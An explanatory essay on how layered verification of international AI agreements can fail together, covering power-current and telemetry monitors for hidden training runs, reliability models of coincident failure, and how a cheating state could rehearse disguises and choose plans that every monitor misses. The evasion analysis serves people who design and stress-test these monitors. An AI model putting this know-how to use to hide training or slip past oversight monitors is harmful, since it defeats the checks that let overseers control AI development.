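# Accidental and deliberate common-mode failure in layered verification

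## Layered verification and failures that several layers share

Layered verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreement by several different methods at once, so that one method may catch a violation that another misses. Safety engineers call this principle defence in depth and apply it in nuclear plants, aircraft and railway signalling. Researchers working on international rules for artificial intelligence now propose it for AI chips and data centres. Its best-known weakness is that several methods can fail together. Engineers have studied how often this happens by accident, mostly by having several people write the same program and testing each version on random inputs. A government that means to cheat instead looks for a violation that all the methods miss, and needs to find only one.

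### A training run reported as customer service

Suppose a group of states has agreed that none of them will train a very large AI model without approval from the others. One state declares a data centre with several thousand specialised AI chips and tells inspectors that the chips run a customer-service assistant. That work is inference, in which a finished model answers questions. In training, the chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers to improve its answers. The declaration is true for much of the day, but at other times the same chips train the forbidden model, and the state's records list those hours as customer service too.

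*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what inspectors would have to establish in such a case. They must confirm that the declared work is what the state claims and obeys the rules, and that nobody does undeclared work, either on chips the inspectors know about or in data centres they do not know about. Inspectors want more than one layer for each of these claims, where a layer is a means of checking compliance that can raise an alarm by itself. Baker and colleagues use the word a little more strictly, for a family of similar mechanisms that covers every claim, and count six such families, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes.

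A sensor on the power supply is one candidate. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply line of a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, served a language model or trained one. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to current from the permitted work. The monitor flagged any five-second stretch that looked unlike that work, and raised an alarm when it had flagged three of five consecutive stretches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that modelling only the permitted work is likely to be more robust between states than training a classifier to distinguish training from inference.

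A monitor of this kind can miss a violation or raise an alarm when no violation has occurred. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among declared inference, and the monitor caught them all. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One event is a poor basis for a rate, but if the rate held for 1,000 chips with a probe on each, inspectors would face more than a hundred false alarms an hour. The result also comes from one chip and a small model, with an operator who could not touch the probe. Kimpson did not test an operator who tunes the disguise to the detector, and for a treaty that omission matters more than the 188 detections.

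Lowering a detector's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presents a classifier that uses nine readings NVIDIA chips already report, such as power draw and temperature. On runs it had not seen before, it recognised 98.9 per cent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the rest. It outputs the probability that a chip is training, and the user chooses the threshold for flagging a run. A regulator looking for covert training would set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company with honest customers would set it higher.

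### Alarms and votes

With several layers in place, somebody has to decide what counts as detection. The usual assumption is one-out-of-N detection: an alarm from any single layer counts. An evasion plan is one particular way of breaking the agreement and hiding it. For a plan x, let mᵢ(x) be 1 if layer i misses the plan and 0 if the layer raises an alarm. The plan succeeds only if

m₁(x) × m₂(x) × … × m_N(x) = 1,

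which requires every layer to miss it. A plan that meets this condition is a shared gap. (Real layers are less tidy, since a sensor may catch a plan on Monday and miss the same plan on Tuesday, and then each mᵢ becomes a probability.)

One-out-of-N detection, which counts an alarm from any single layer, helps inspectors catch cheating but also produces more false alarms. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) discusses the same arrangement for intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. Adding a detector can only raise the share of attacks detected, but each one brings its own false alarms and running costs. If six layers each raise a false alarm in one month out of a hundred, the whole regime raises one in up to six months out of a hundred. States that tire of this may decide to act only when two layers agree, which abandons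 one-out-of-N detection because a cheater can then trip one layer without prompting a response.

Computers that control machinery often use a different rule, the majority vote. Three programs compute the same output and the machine follows any two that agree, so two programs that make the same mistake outvote the third. More generally, once half of the programs are wrong, the correct ones can no longer outvote them. Cheating is harder under one-out-of-N detection, because a single working layer is enough to expose the plan. Failure rates for voted systems therefore do not apply directly to verification, even when no one is trying to cheat.

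Voting among identical copies of a machine protects against wear, because the copies wear out at different times, but not against a design mistake, because every copy contains it. In the 1970s engineers developed design diversity, which means building the redundant parts differently so that they do not share design faults. In N-version programming, its best-known form, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and a further component compares the outputs or takes a vote. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) traces the idea back to nineteenth-century discussions of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers and describes two modern cases. The system that controls rail traffic at Rome's Termini station takes a majority vote among three sections, whose software comes from different teams working in different programming languages. The Airbus A320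 controls its pitch with two types of computer from different manufacturers, and each type runs two different programs. The two programs check each other, and if they disagree, the computer cuts off its output and another computer takes over.

Shared mistakes can survive all this. Powell and colleagues list correlated faults among the main causes of failure in N-version systems. In *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, Popov and Strigini (2001) complained that engineers badly lacked knowledge of how much diversity improves reliability in practice.

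A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions or layers fail on the same input, whatever the reason, so a tester can count coincident failures without knowing their causes. Common-mode failure is the wider term, and covers the failure of several layers from one cause or on the same case. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which many engineers use as a dictionary of the field, emphasizes causes: related faults have a common cause and usually produce similar errors, which lead to common-mode failures. It also notes that unrelated faults, especially omissions, sometimes produce similar errors. Whether the failures share a cause matters to an inspector because it affects the repair. One correction fixes two sensors that run the same faulty software, but no single correction exists when two unrelated layers happen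 to miss the same plan, and examining the layers one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

### What "independent" can mean

Arguments for layered verification often rest on the word "independent", and the word has three meanings that are easy to confuse. Sometimes it describes the people: separate teams built the two versions without consulting each other. Sometimes it describes the mechanisms, as when one layer measures electric current and another relies on an employee who talks. Baker and colleagues use it in this way when they call their six layers "largely independent", meaning that each, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. Statisticians use the word for the failures themselves. Two layers fail independently if learning that the first has missed a violation leaves the probability that the second misses it unchanged. Only then does the multiplication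 hold:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses).

If two layers each miss one violation in 1,000, the first will miss 1,000 out of a million varied violations. If the layers' failures are statistically independent, the second layer catches 999 of those and one violation escapes both. But if whatever made the violations hard for the first layer also makes the second miss half of them, 500 escape, even though each layer's own miss rate is unchanged. The individual miss rates alone show only that the joint miss rate lies between zero, where the second layer catches everything the first misses, and one in 1,000, where it catches none of it.

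Littlewood and Strigini point out that early writers on fault-tolerant software hoped independent teams would write independent versions, which would then fail independently. Experiments with separately written programs, including one by Knight and Leveson in 1986, did not support this. According to *Diversity*, a research overview from the Centre for Software Reliability at City St George's in London, nobody should expect two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands to fail together only once in a million. (A demand is a single case that a system must handle.) Keeping teams apart stops them from copying each other's mistakes, but they still work from the same specification and meet the same hard cases.

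Layers that rely on separate mechanisms are more promising, but they can still fail together. Baker and colleagues give an example when explaining why they consider only very large uses of chips. Power sensors would probably miss a state running a powerful model on a small scale, because so little computing could fall within their margin of error. Interviews and whistleblower programmes would also be unreliable, because so few people would need to know. The small scale would undermine both kinds of check, even though they have no part in common.

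### Accidents, attacks and chosen cases

French researchers in Toulouse did much of the work on classifying faults by intention. In *Fautes accidentelles et fautes intentionnelles*, Laprie and Deswarte separate accidental faults, which people commit by mistake, from intentional ones. They divide intentional faults into malicious ones and compromises, such as a satellite designer's decision to leave out radiation shielding because it would make the satellite too heavy to launch. They admit that the boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Somebody who leaves a hidden way into a computer system may plan a break-in or may only want to make maintenance easier, and a malicious person will often try to pass a deliberate fault off as an accident. An accident can also have the same effect as an attack. In the early 1970s, a fault at MIT displayed every user's name and password on terminals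 across the campus. Deswarte, Kanoun and Laprie (1998), in *Diversity against accidental and deliberate faults*, later proposed diversity as a defence against both design faults and intrusions.

In the verification of a treaty, at least three things can defeat a layer, and Kimpson's current probe can illustrate them all.

The first is accident. Before the monitor can work, inspectors must record samples of the permitted work on the state's own chips, and they may forget one kind. When the samples left out idle time altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, and it does the agreement little harm because the inspectors see at once that something is wrong. When idle samples were missing from the recordings used to train the monitor but present in those used to set its alarm threshold, the threshold rose, and the monitor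 missed all 188 episodes without raising any alarm on permitted work. This is a silent failure, and it too can happen by accident.

The second is an attack on the layer, in which an operator could run training while the inspectors record their samples, so that the monitor treats training as normal. This failure is also silent. Inspectors can look for silent failures by running some training openly and checking that the monitor flags it. This test exposed the accidental failure, because the blinded monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of the open training. It did not expose one of the deliberate corruptions, because that monitor still flagged open training almost every time while missing some hidden training.

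A state can also cheat without tampering with any layer, and this possibility is central to the subject. The inspectors have made no careless mistakes, but each layer, like any real instrument, handles some cases badly, and the state chooses a plan that falls among those cases. Avižienis and colleagues call such a weak spot a vulnerability. It is usually unintentional, and only the state's use of it is malicious.

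Rahman and Tajdari's experiments suggest how much a violator could raise the miss rate by choosing its disguise. Over five rounds they invented ways to disguise training runs, retrained their classifier on them and invented new ones, until they had 20 families of disguise. They then tested the classifier on each family after training it on all the others. Average accuracy was 92.2 per cent, but accuracy against the hardest family was 43 per cent. The average would matter if violators picked disguises at random, but a state that had done the same experiments would use the hardest family, and might accept a considerable loss of efficiency to do so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an illustration in which slowing a training run until it resembles inference doubles the time or the number of chips needed, and doubts that this would deter a determined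 government.

Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the regime as a whole. A state that wants the lowest risk of exposure will violate the agreement wherever detection is least likely, so the regime's overall probability of detection is roughly that of its weakest point. They note that this may not hold if a state commits many small violations in different places. Adding layers at a known data centre does not help if the state can train in an undiscovered one. At any one point, though, the state must still get past every layer there.

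Probability can still be useful here. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a deliberate attack remains uncertain for both sides, because the attacker does not fully know the system and its owner does not know what the attacker will try. They also admit that extrapolating from past data is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments, and a violation of an AI agreement would be an attack of this kind.

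A test may show that two verification layers fail together on one random input in a million. That figure measures how rarely random inputs fall in the gap the layers share. Inspectors can't use it to judge how hard the gap would be for a cheater to find, and a cheater needs only one plan that works.

The other question is whether diversity helps more or less against an opponent than against accident. Littlewood and Strigini's example of a service that runs on many separate servers shows why the answer is not obvious. If an intruder has to guess a different password for each server, N servers mean N times the work, but if all the servers contain the same back door, the extra servers add almost no work. Running different software on each server would remove that particular risk, but the intruder could still search for a weakness that the programs share.

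## Probability models of failures that coincide by accident

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a probability model of how often programs written by separate teams fail together because the teams meet the same hard cases. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that deliberately work in different ways. Both models concern programming mistakes, but their algebra requires only a set of cases and a probability of failure for each, so it also fits layers of verification, as long as the cases arrive by chance.

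### The Eckhardt and Lee model

The model involves two random draws, one of a demand and one of a program. Q(x) is the probability that the next demand in normal use is x. For an aircraft's flight software, Q(x) is high for straight and level flight and low for a landing in severe wind shear.

Even when the specification, staff and tools are fixed, nobody can say in advance exactly which program a team will write or which faults it will contain. Eckhardt and Lee therefore imagine a population of all the programs that teams might write from one specification, and treat each team's program as a random draw from it. The uncertainty is about which program the team will produce, but once written, a program that fails on a demand once will fail on that demand every time.

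The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on demand x. Eckhardt and Lee called it the intensity of coincident errors, and Littlewood and Miller gave it its current name. If one team in ten would write software that mishandles the wind-shear landing, θ is 0.1 for that demand. The value depends on how people work as well as on the demand. Salako's *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (2012) gives ambiguous specifications and inadequate debugging as examples of factors that raise θ for the demands they affect.

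The derivation takes three steps. Write X for a demand drawn at random from Q, and E for an average over such draws. The probability that one version fails is then the average difficulty:

P(one version fails) = Σ Q(x) θ(x) = E[θ(X)].

Now fix a single demand x and let two teams work separately. Knowing what one team wrote reveals nothing about what the other wrote, so the two probabilities multiply:

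P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².

On any one known demand, then, the two versions do fail independently. The last step averages over demands, because nobody knows which one will come next:

P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) θ(x)² = E[θ(X)²].

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging that definition gives the central result:

E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var θ(X).

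The first term on the right is the product of the two versions' failure rates, which is how often both would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between demands. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every demand that can occur is equally hard. Otherwise, separately built versions fail together more often than the product of their failure rates.

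Suppose that 1 per cent of demands have θ = 0.1 and that no program ever fails on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of demands, or one in 1,000. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on one demand in a million. In the model, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² of demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many. This is because the first version fails only on the hard demands, and on those the second version fails one time in ten.

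The gap depends on how difficulty is spread across demands, even if the failure rate of a single version stays the same. In each row below, θ is zero on every demand that is not hard.

| Share of demands that are hard | θ on the hard demands | One version fails | Both versions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
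| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row every program fails on the same few demands, so a second version adds no protection. Eckhardt and Lee therefore warn against taking low difficulty as evidence of independence. Programs that almost never fail can still be strongly dependent if their rare failures occur on the same demands.

Two unconnected programs can be statistically dependent, which Eckhardt and Lee illustrate with a pair of coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If somebody picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected from independent coins. Neither coin influences the other, but they are dependent because they share a condition that the observer does not know.

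Extra versions help less than they would if versions failed independently. The system fails with probability E[θ(X)ᴺ] under one-out-of-N detection. In the 1 per cent example, each additional version divides the joint rate by ten, compared with 1,000 under independence. Eckhardt and Lee worked through majority voting, using an invented population because they had no data on real ones. A single version failed about twice in 10,000 demands. Five versions reduced the failure rate by a factor of roughly 100, compared with more than 100,000 under independence. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen versions, compared with five under independence. Extra versions can even raise the failure rate under majority voting, because a larger vote is more likely to go wrong on a demand that defeats more than half the population. Under one-out-of-N detection, another version may not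 lower the joint rate, but it cannot raise it.

### Pumps and sensors

Physical equipment behaves similarly. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a model that Hughes published in 1987, apparently without knowing of Eckhardt and Lee's work. In this model, the cases are operating environments. For example, an emergency cooling system might have two pumps of the same type, either of which is enough. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, one environment in ten stops every such pump and the rest stop none, so the second pump adds no protection. If each pump instead had the same one-in-ten chance of failing in every environment, both would fail only one time in a hundred.

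Littlewood generalised this model so that a component can work one day and fail the next in the same environment. A current sensor behaves more like this than like a program that always repeats its mistakes. Success or failure in a given environment becomes a probability instead of a certainty, but the formula for the joint failure rate has the same form. Sensor noise therefore does not remove the dependence that comes from shared hard cases.

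### Forced diversity and the Littlewood and Miller model

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two teams draw their programs from one population, so they find the same demands hard. A project manager can try to change this by making the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, so that what is hard for one is less likely to be hard for the other. This is called forced diversity.

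Littlewood and Miller give each method its own difficulty function. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that a program written with method A fails on x, and θ_B(x) the same for method B. If the teams work separately, the probability that both programs fail on a known demand is again a product, θ_A(x) θ_B(x). Averaging over demands gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X) θ_B(X)] = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)).

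The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if demands that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If the two methods have the same difficulty function, the covariance equals the variance and the model reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, forced diversity could in principle do better than independence.

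Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard for each method, with θ = 0.1 on those and zero elsewhere. If the two sets of hard demands are the same, the joint rate is one in 10,000, as before. If they do not overlap, no demand can make both programs fail and the joint rate is zero, although each program still fails once in 1,000 demands. The covariance is then minus one in a million, which exactly cancels the independence term.

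Partial overlap reduces the benefit. If the methods share a tenth of their hard demands, the joint failure rate is one in 100,000, which is a tenth of the rate for two teams using the same method and ten times the rate under independence. The joint rate matches independence when the overlap falls to 1 per cent of the hard demands, as it would if the two sets were scattered at random. Doing better than independence requires deliberately keeping the sets apart.

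A weaker claim for forced diversity needs no negative covariance. The average of (θ_A(X) − θ_B(X))² cannot be below zero, and expanding the square gives

E[θ_A(X) θ_B(X)] ≤ ½ (E[θ_A(X)²] + E[θ_B(X)²]).

The joint rate of a mixed pair is therefore at most the average of the rates for two A versions and two B versions. An AB pair is the better choice when there is no reason to prefer AA to BB. Littlewood illustrates this with invented failure records for equipment of two types. His estimated probability that both components fail is lowest for the mixed pair, at 0.0656, compared with 0.0906 for two of type A and 0.0756 for two of type B. Independence would give 0.0288, so the covariance is still positive. With five components and three types to choose from, the same reasoning favours a 2-2-1 split over 3-1-1.

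These preferences depend on having no reason to rate one method above the other. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a manager who picks the most reliable method, A, and then looks for one as different from it as possible. Method B might have its worst failures on a separate 1 per cent of demands, with θ = 0.5 there, and still fail with probability 0.2 on the demands where A is most likely to fail. The AB pair then fails together twice as often as two A versions would. Two mediocre methods can also make a better pair than the two best ones because their weaknesses overlap less. Under two-out-of-three voting, even the basic preference for mixing methods can fail, and Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best design whose conditions anyone could check in practice.

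It is doubtful that real projects ever achieve negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming it for a real system, and mention only a rather contrived experiment in which it appeared. In *Design Diversity*, a shorter paper from the same year, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) consider a reactor with one protection channel that reads temperature and another that reads pressure. They expect such channels to fail together more often than independence predicts, even though the physical mechanisms are separate. Independence would require difficulty to be constant for at least one channel, or its variations to cancel out over the whole range of demands. Power sensors and whistleblowers call for the same caution, because small violations are harder for both to detect, which raises the covariance.

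### The assumptions behind the formulas

Both models assume that demands come from a fixed probability distribution and that nobody selects them. Eckhardt and Lee explicitly treat successive inputs as independent draws from the same distribution, Q. The joint failure rate therefore depends on the pattern of use as well as on the two versions. If the hard demands in the first example became five times as common, a single version would fail once in 200 demands and both would fail together once in 2,000, even with no change to the code.

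Testing has the same limitation, because the confidence it provides carries over to operation only if the test demands arise in the same proportions as the real ones. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate no worse than one in 10,000 demands requires about 46,000 test demands without a failure. Engineers completed a test of this kind on the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

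Multiplying the teams' failure probabilities on each known demand also assumes that the teams are completely separate. Salako defines this strictly, so that an observer inside one team should be unable to tell whether another team exists. He notes that real projects may fall short because developers attend similar courses and use the same reference books, and managers send every team the same corrections to the specification. Among models that assume separate teams, Eckhardt and Lee's is the cautious choice. Nobody has a method for measuring how far a real pair of teams departs from it, so Salako recommends it to assessors who want to err on the safe side. The model is not guaranteed to be cautious if the teams were not separate.

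The results are also averages over the versions that teams might have built, so they do not describe the pair that a project has. Suppose all failures on the hard 1 per cent of demands come from one possible mistake, which one team in ten makes. Both teams make it in one pair of programs out of a hundred, and that pair fails together once in every hundred demands. The other ninety-nine pairs never fail together. No pair has the average rate of one in 10,000 that the formula gives.

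Littlewood and colleagues work through a similar case with five possible demands and four possible programs, some more likely than others. A single version fails with probability 0.0058, and two fail together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times what independence would give. The actual joint rate ranges from zero to 0.0085, depending on which two programs the teams write. For a known pair, the formula still holds if each θ is replaced by 1 on the demands where that program fails and 0 elsewhere, but using it requires knowing how both programs behave on every demand.

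Engineers usually can't estimate θ(x), because that would take many separately written versions of the same program and a real project has two or three. Hardware is easier because the same type of pump or sensor is used in many places and its failures are recorded. For software, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini suggest in their shorter paper a rough bound that avoids θ. It assumes that potential faults occur independently of one another. An assessor multiplies an upper limit on one version's failure rate by the probability that the most likely fault is present. With a failure rate of one in 1,000 and a fault that one team in ten makes, the bound is one in 10,000, the same as the model's figure.

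A cheating state chooses its evasion plan, so demands are no longer drawn at random, as the average that produced both the variance and the covariance assumes. The state may also break the assumption of separate work if it can interfere with several layers while inspectors are setting them up, for example by corrupting the recordings of permitted work that they use to calibrate two sensors. Cheating does not invalidate the average over possible versions, but the state has to get past the particular layers that inspectors have installed, and it may be able to learn more about those than θ can express.

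## Models in which an opponent chooses the case

In both models of accident, a probability distribution Q settles which case comes next, and the joint failure rate of two layers is an average over cases, weighted by Q. A state that means to cheat picks the case itself. If it knows how likely each layer is to miss each evasion plan, it will pick the plan most likely to get past them all, and the average becomes a maximum:

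accident: P(both miss) = Σ Q(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x)

opponent: P(both miss) = max θ_A(x) θ_B(x), taken over every plan x.

Q does not appear in the second line. A plan that would occur by chance once in a billion violations matters as much as the most common one, because the state can choose it deliberately. An opponent with this knowledge always does at least as well as chance, because a maximum is never smaller than an average of the same numbers. How much better it does depends on what it can learn about the layers.

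### A million evasion plans

Suppose a state has 1,000,000 possible evasion plans, and each layer misses 1,000 of them every time and always catches the rest. (The numbers here and in later examples are invented unless they come from a source.) Suppose each layer's 1,000 missed plans are scattered at random among the million. A violator who picks a plan at random then gets past one layer once in 1,000 tries, past two layers once in a million, and past three once in a billion.

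A state that can search freely succeeds whenever a shared gap exists. Each of the 1,000 plans that the first layer misses has a one-in-1,000 chance of defeating the second layer as well, so two layers have one shared gap on average. The chance that they have none is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the state has about a 63 per cent chance of success. A third layer cuts the average number of shared gaps to 0.001 and the state's chance of success to about 0.1 per cent.

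The last column of the table assumes that each layer still misses one plan in 1,000 but that the state can choose from a billion plans.

| Layers | A random violation passes all | A free search succeeds, 1 million plans | A free search succeeds, 1 billion plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | certain | certain |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 63% | almost certain |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 63% |
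| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Each added layer cuts the chance that a random violation goes undetected by a factor of 1,000. When the state can search freely for a plan that every layer misses, the first layer gives no protection and the second very little, but the third cuts the state's chances more than 600-fold. Protection rises sharply once the average number of plans that every layer misses falls below one. That average is the number of possible plans multiplied by the miss rate of every layer, so it grows as the state invents new disguises. The number of possible plans has no effect on the figures for random violations. The number of layers needed against a searching state depends on how many evasion plans a real agreement would leave open, which nobody knows.

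Assuming that gaps are scattered at random also favours the inspectors, because real layers tend to share hard cases. If half of the plans that defeat the first layer also defeat the second, the pair has 500 shared gaps. A random violation then passes both layers 500 times as often as before. The chance that a searching state succeeds rises only from 63 per cent to certainty, because it gains little from further shared gaps once one exists.

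### Rehearsal

A free search requires the state to learn which plans each layer misses. One way is rehearsal, which means trying a plan on a copy of a layer before using it for real. A state could buy the same model of current probe that the inspectors use, or train its own version of a published classifier. It would have much more trouble copying an employee who might talk.

In the million-plan example, a state with a copy of only the first layer can find all 1,000 plans that defeat it. If the state then uses one of them against both real layers, the second layer misses it with probability 0.1 per cent. Without the copy, the chance of defeating both layers would have been one in a million. Testing plans on the copy removes the first layer's whole contribution, so the agreement depends on the second layer alone.

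Repeated attempts raise a state's odds of evading detection. A state that tries 100 different rehearsed plans has about a 9.5 per cent chance of getting at least one past the second layer, compared with one in 10,000 for 100 plans picked blindly. Under one-out-of-N detection, each failed attempt sets off an alarm, so a state could make 100 attempts only if inspectors dismissed most of the alarms as false. That is more plausible where false alarms are common, as they would be in a regime with 1,000 current probes if each were as prone to them as Kimpson's single event suggests.

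Layers that use separate mechanisms can be easier to rehearse against. Suppose a plan combines one of 1,000 ways to disguise power use with one of 1,000 ways to disguise network traffic, again giving a million plans. The power sensor responds only to the first disguise, and the network monitor only to the second. Each misses one of its 1,000 disguises. A random plan passes both layers once in a million times, as statistical independence predicts. But a shared gap must exist, because the state can combine the two disguises that work. If it can rehearse on each layer separately, it finds them within 2,000 trials. If it saw only whether either layer had raised an alarm, it might need a million.

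Inspectors do better when the disguise that defeats one layer makes the plan more visible to another. For example, a state that slows a training run until its power use resembles that of inference also makes the run last longer, which gives employees more time to notice and report it. The state therefore can't plan its evasion of each layer separately.

### When a second layer helps more, and when less

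A state with partial knowledge knows how the inspectors build their layers, and so which plans are hard to detect, but not which faults the installed layers have. Such a state knows the difficulty function θ. If the inspectors draw both layers from one population, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the state's best plan succeeds against one layer with probability θ_max, the largest value of θ, and against two layers with probability θ_max². The second layer therefore multiplies the state's chance of success by θ_max.

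Against accident, the second layer cuts the miss rate from E[θ] to E[θ²], a factor of E[θ]/E[θ²]. No plan has a difficulty above θ_max, so θ² is never more than θ_max × θ. Averaging both sides gives E[θ²] ≤ θ_max E[θ], and rearranging gives

1/θ_max ≤ E[θ] / E[θ²].

A second layer of the same kind thus never helps more against this opponent than against accident. This comparison follows arithmetically from Eckhardt and Lee's formula, but they did not make it themselves, since they treated only random inputs.

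The improvement factors against accident and against an opponent can be equal. If 1 per cent of cases have θ = 0.1 and the rest have θ = 0, adding a second layer reduces misses tenfold against both. Suppose a further 0.01 per cent of cases have θ = 1, so that they defeat every layer of this kind. One layer then misses 11 random violations in 10,000 and two layers together miss 2 in 10,000, so the factor against accident falls to 5.5. The opponent picks one of the cases with θ = 1 and gets past both layers every time, so the factor against the opponent falls to 1, which means the second layer gives no benefit.

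When the layers are of different kinds, adding a second one can help more against an opponent than against accident. Suppose that each of two layers has a 10 per cent chance of missing any given ordinary plan, independently of the other. Each layer also always misses one rare plan, which the other layer misses only 1 per cent of the time. Random violations practically never use these two plans, so against accident the second layer reduces the miss rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, or 10-fold. An opponent facing either layer alone can succeed every time by using the plan that layer always misses. With both layers in place, each of the rare plans succeeds with probability 1 × 0.01, and an ordinary plan with probability 0.1 × 0.1. Every plan therefore has a 1 per cent chance of success, so the second layer cuts the opponent's chances 100-fold.

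| Layers and violator | One layer misses | Both layers miss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same population, accident | 0.11% | 0.02% | 5.5-fold |
| Same population, opponent | 100% | 100% | none |
| Private gaps, accident | 10% | 1% | 10-fold |
| Private gaps, opponent | 100% | 1% | 100-fold |

The opponent and a random violator both get past the pair 1 per cent of the time. The improvement is larger against the opponent because its whole advantage over chance came from weak spots that the second layer happened to cover.

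Two layers that do not influence each other fail independently on any fixed plan, and each misses that plan no more often than its worst miss rate. The opponent's chance of getting past both is therefore at most the product of the two worst rates, though the same does not hold for average rates. If no plan gets past layer A more than 20 per cent of the time or layer B more than 30 per cent of the time, no plan gets past both more than 6 per cent of the time.

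If a program always misses a certain plan, its worst rate is 100 per cent, and multiplying by that rate does not lower the bound. The bound also assumes independence, which fails if a power cut disables both layers at once. Worst rates are much harder to establish than averages because they cover every plan, including those that nobody has tried.

Littlewood and Miller's preference for mixing methods, when there is no reason to rate one above the other, also holds when an opponent chooses the case. Two layers built by method A let the opponent through with probability θ_A,max², and two built by method B with probability θ_B,max². A mixed pair lets it through with probability at most θ_A,max × θ_B,max, which lies between those two figures and never exceeds their average. In the private-gap example, the opponent always gets past two layers of the same kind but gets past the mixed pair only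 1 per cent of the time.

### Tailored diversity and types of plan

The private-gap pair is an example of tailored diversity, in which designers choose each layer to be strong where the others are known to be weak. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish it from two less ambitious approaches. In separation, designers only isolate the parts from common causes of failure, for instance with separate power supplies or teams, and can at best hope for independence. Forced diversity goes further, but without much of the knowledge that tailoring requires about where each method will fail. In their example of tailoring, engineers select two hardware units so that each is most reliable in a different part of the temperature range.

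Designers can rarely tailor software in this way, because they do not know which mistakes programmers will make. Security offers a better chance, because a defender can sort attacks into categories and find out which tools handle each category badly. The ideal is a joint miss rate of zero, though Littlewood and Strigini expect every layer to miss a few attacks. They also mention an experiment in which different procedures for finding software faults, used together, did better than they would have if their misses were independent.

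Their main example is a manager who must choose two intrusion detectors. As with programming methods, the two best may not make the best pair. Listing the attacks that each detector covers and picking the pair with the widest joint coverage is an improvement, but a detector may catch a given attack on some occasions and miss it on others. Littlewood and Strigini therefore return to the covariance formula, with Q(x) now standing for the probability that the next attack is x. They accept that nobody can know a detector's miss rate for every possible attack in minute detail. What a tester can estimate is a miss rate for each type of attack. For types C₁, C₂ and so on, the formula becomes

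P(both miss) = Σ P(Cᵢ) × (A's miss rate on Cᵢ × B's miss rate on Cᵢ + covariance within Cᵢ).

The covariance between two detectors' miss probabilities within an attack type is zero if at least one detector performs equally well on every attack of that type. Testers can then measure each detector's miss rate separately for each type and multiply the two rates. If performance depends on conditions, testers can split the type, for example into attacks under heavy and light network traffic. If the covariance is unknown, the better detector's miss rate still gives a cruder upper limit on how often both miss attacks of that type. In 2004 few published tests supported such calculations. Most reported only average performance, and one that sorted attacks into eight categories was probably still too coarse.

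Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control the mix of attacks, but they keep the probabilities P(Cᵢ) in the formula. For a cheating state, it makes more sense to drop them and look for the largest single term. The next table does this with invented miss rates for two layers and three types of plan. The second column gives the shares inspectors might guess if violations arose at random.

| Type of evasion plan | Share of random violations | Power sensor misses | Staff interviews miss | Both miss |
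|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large run, disguised as inference | 45% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Large run, undisguised, few trusted staff | 45% | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Small run, few staff | 10% | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Average | | 31% | 41% | 10% |

On average the pair does slightly better than it would if the two failed independently, in which case both would fail about 13 per cent of the time (31 per cent of 41 per cent). That average, in the bottom row, might satisfy an inspector who read nothing else, but a state that knew the whole table would choose a small run and succeed 72 per cent of the time.

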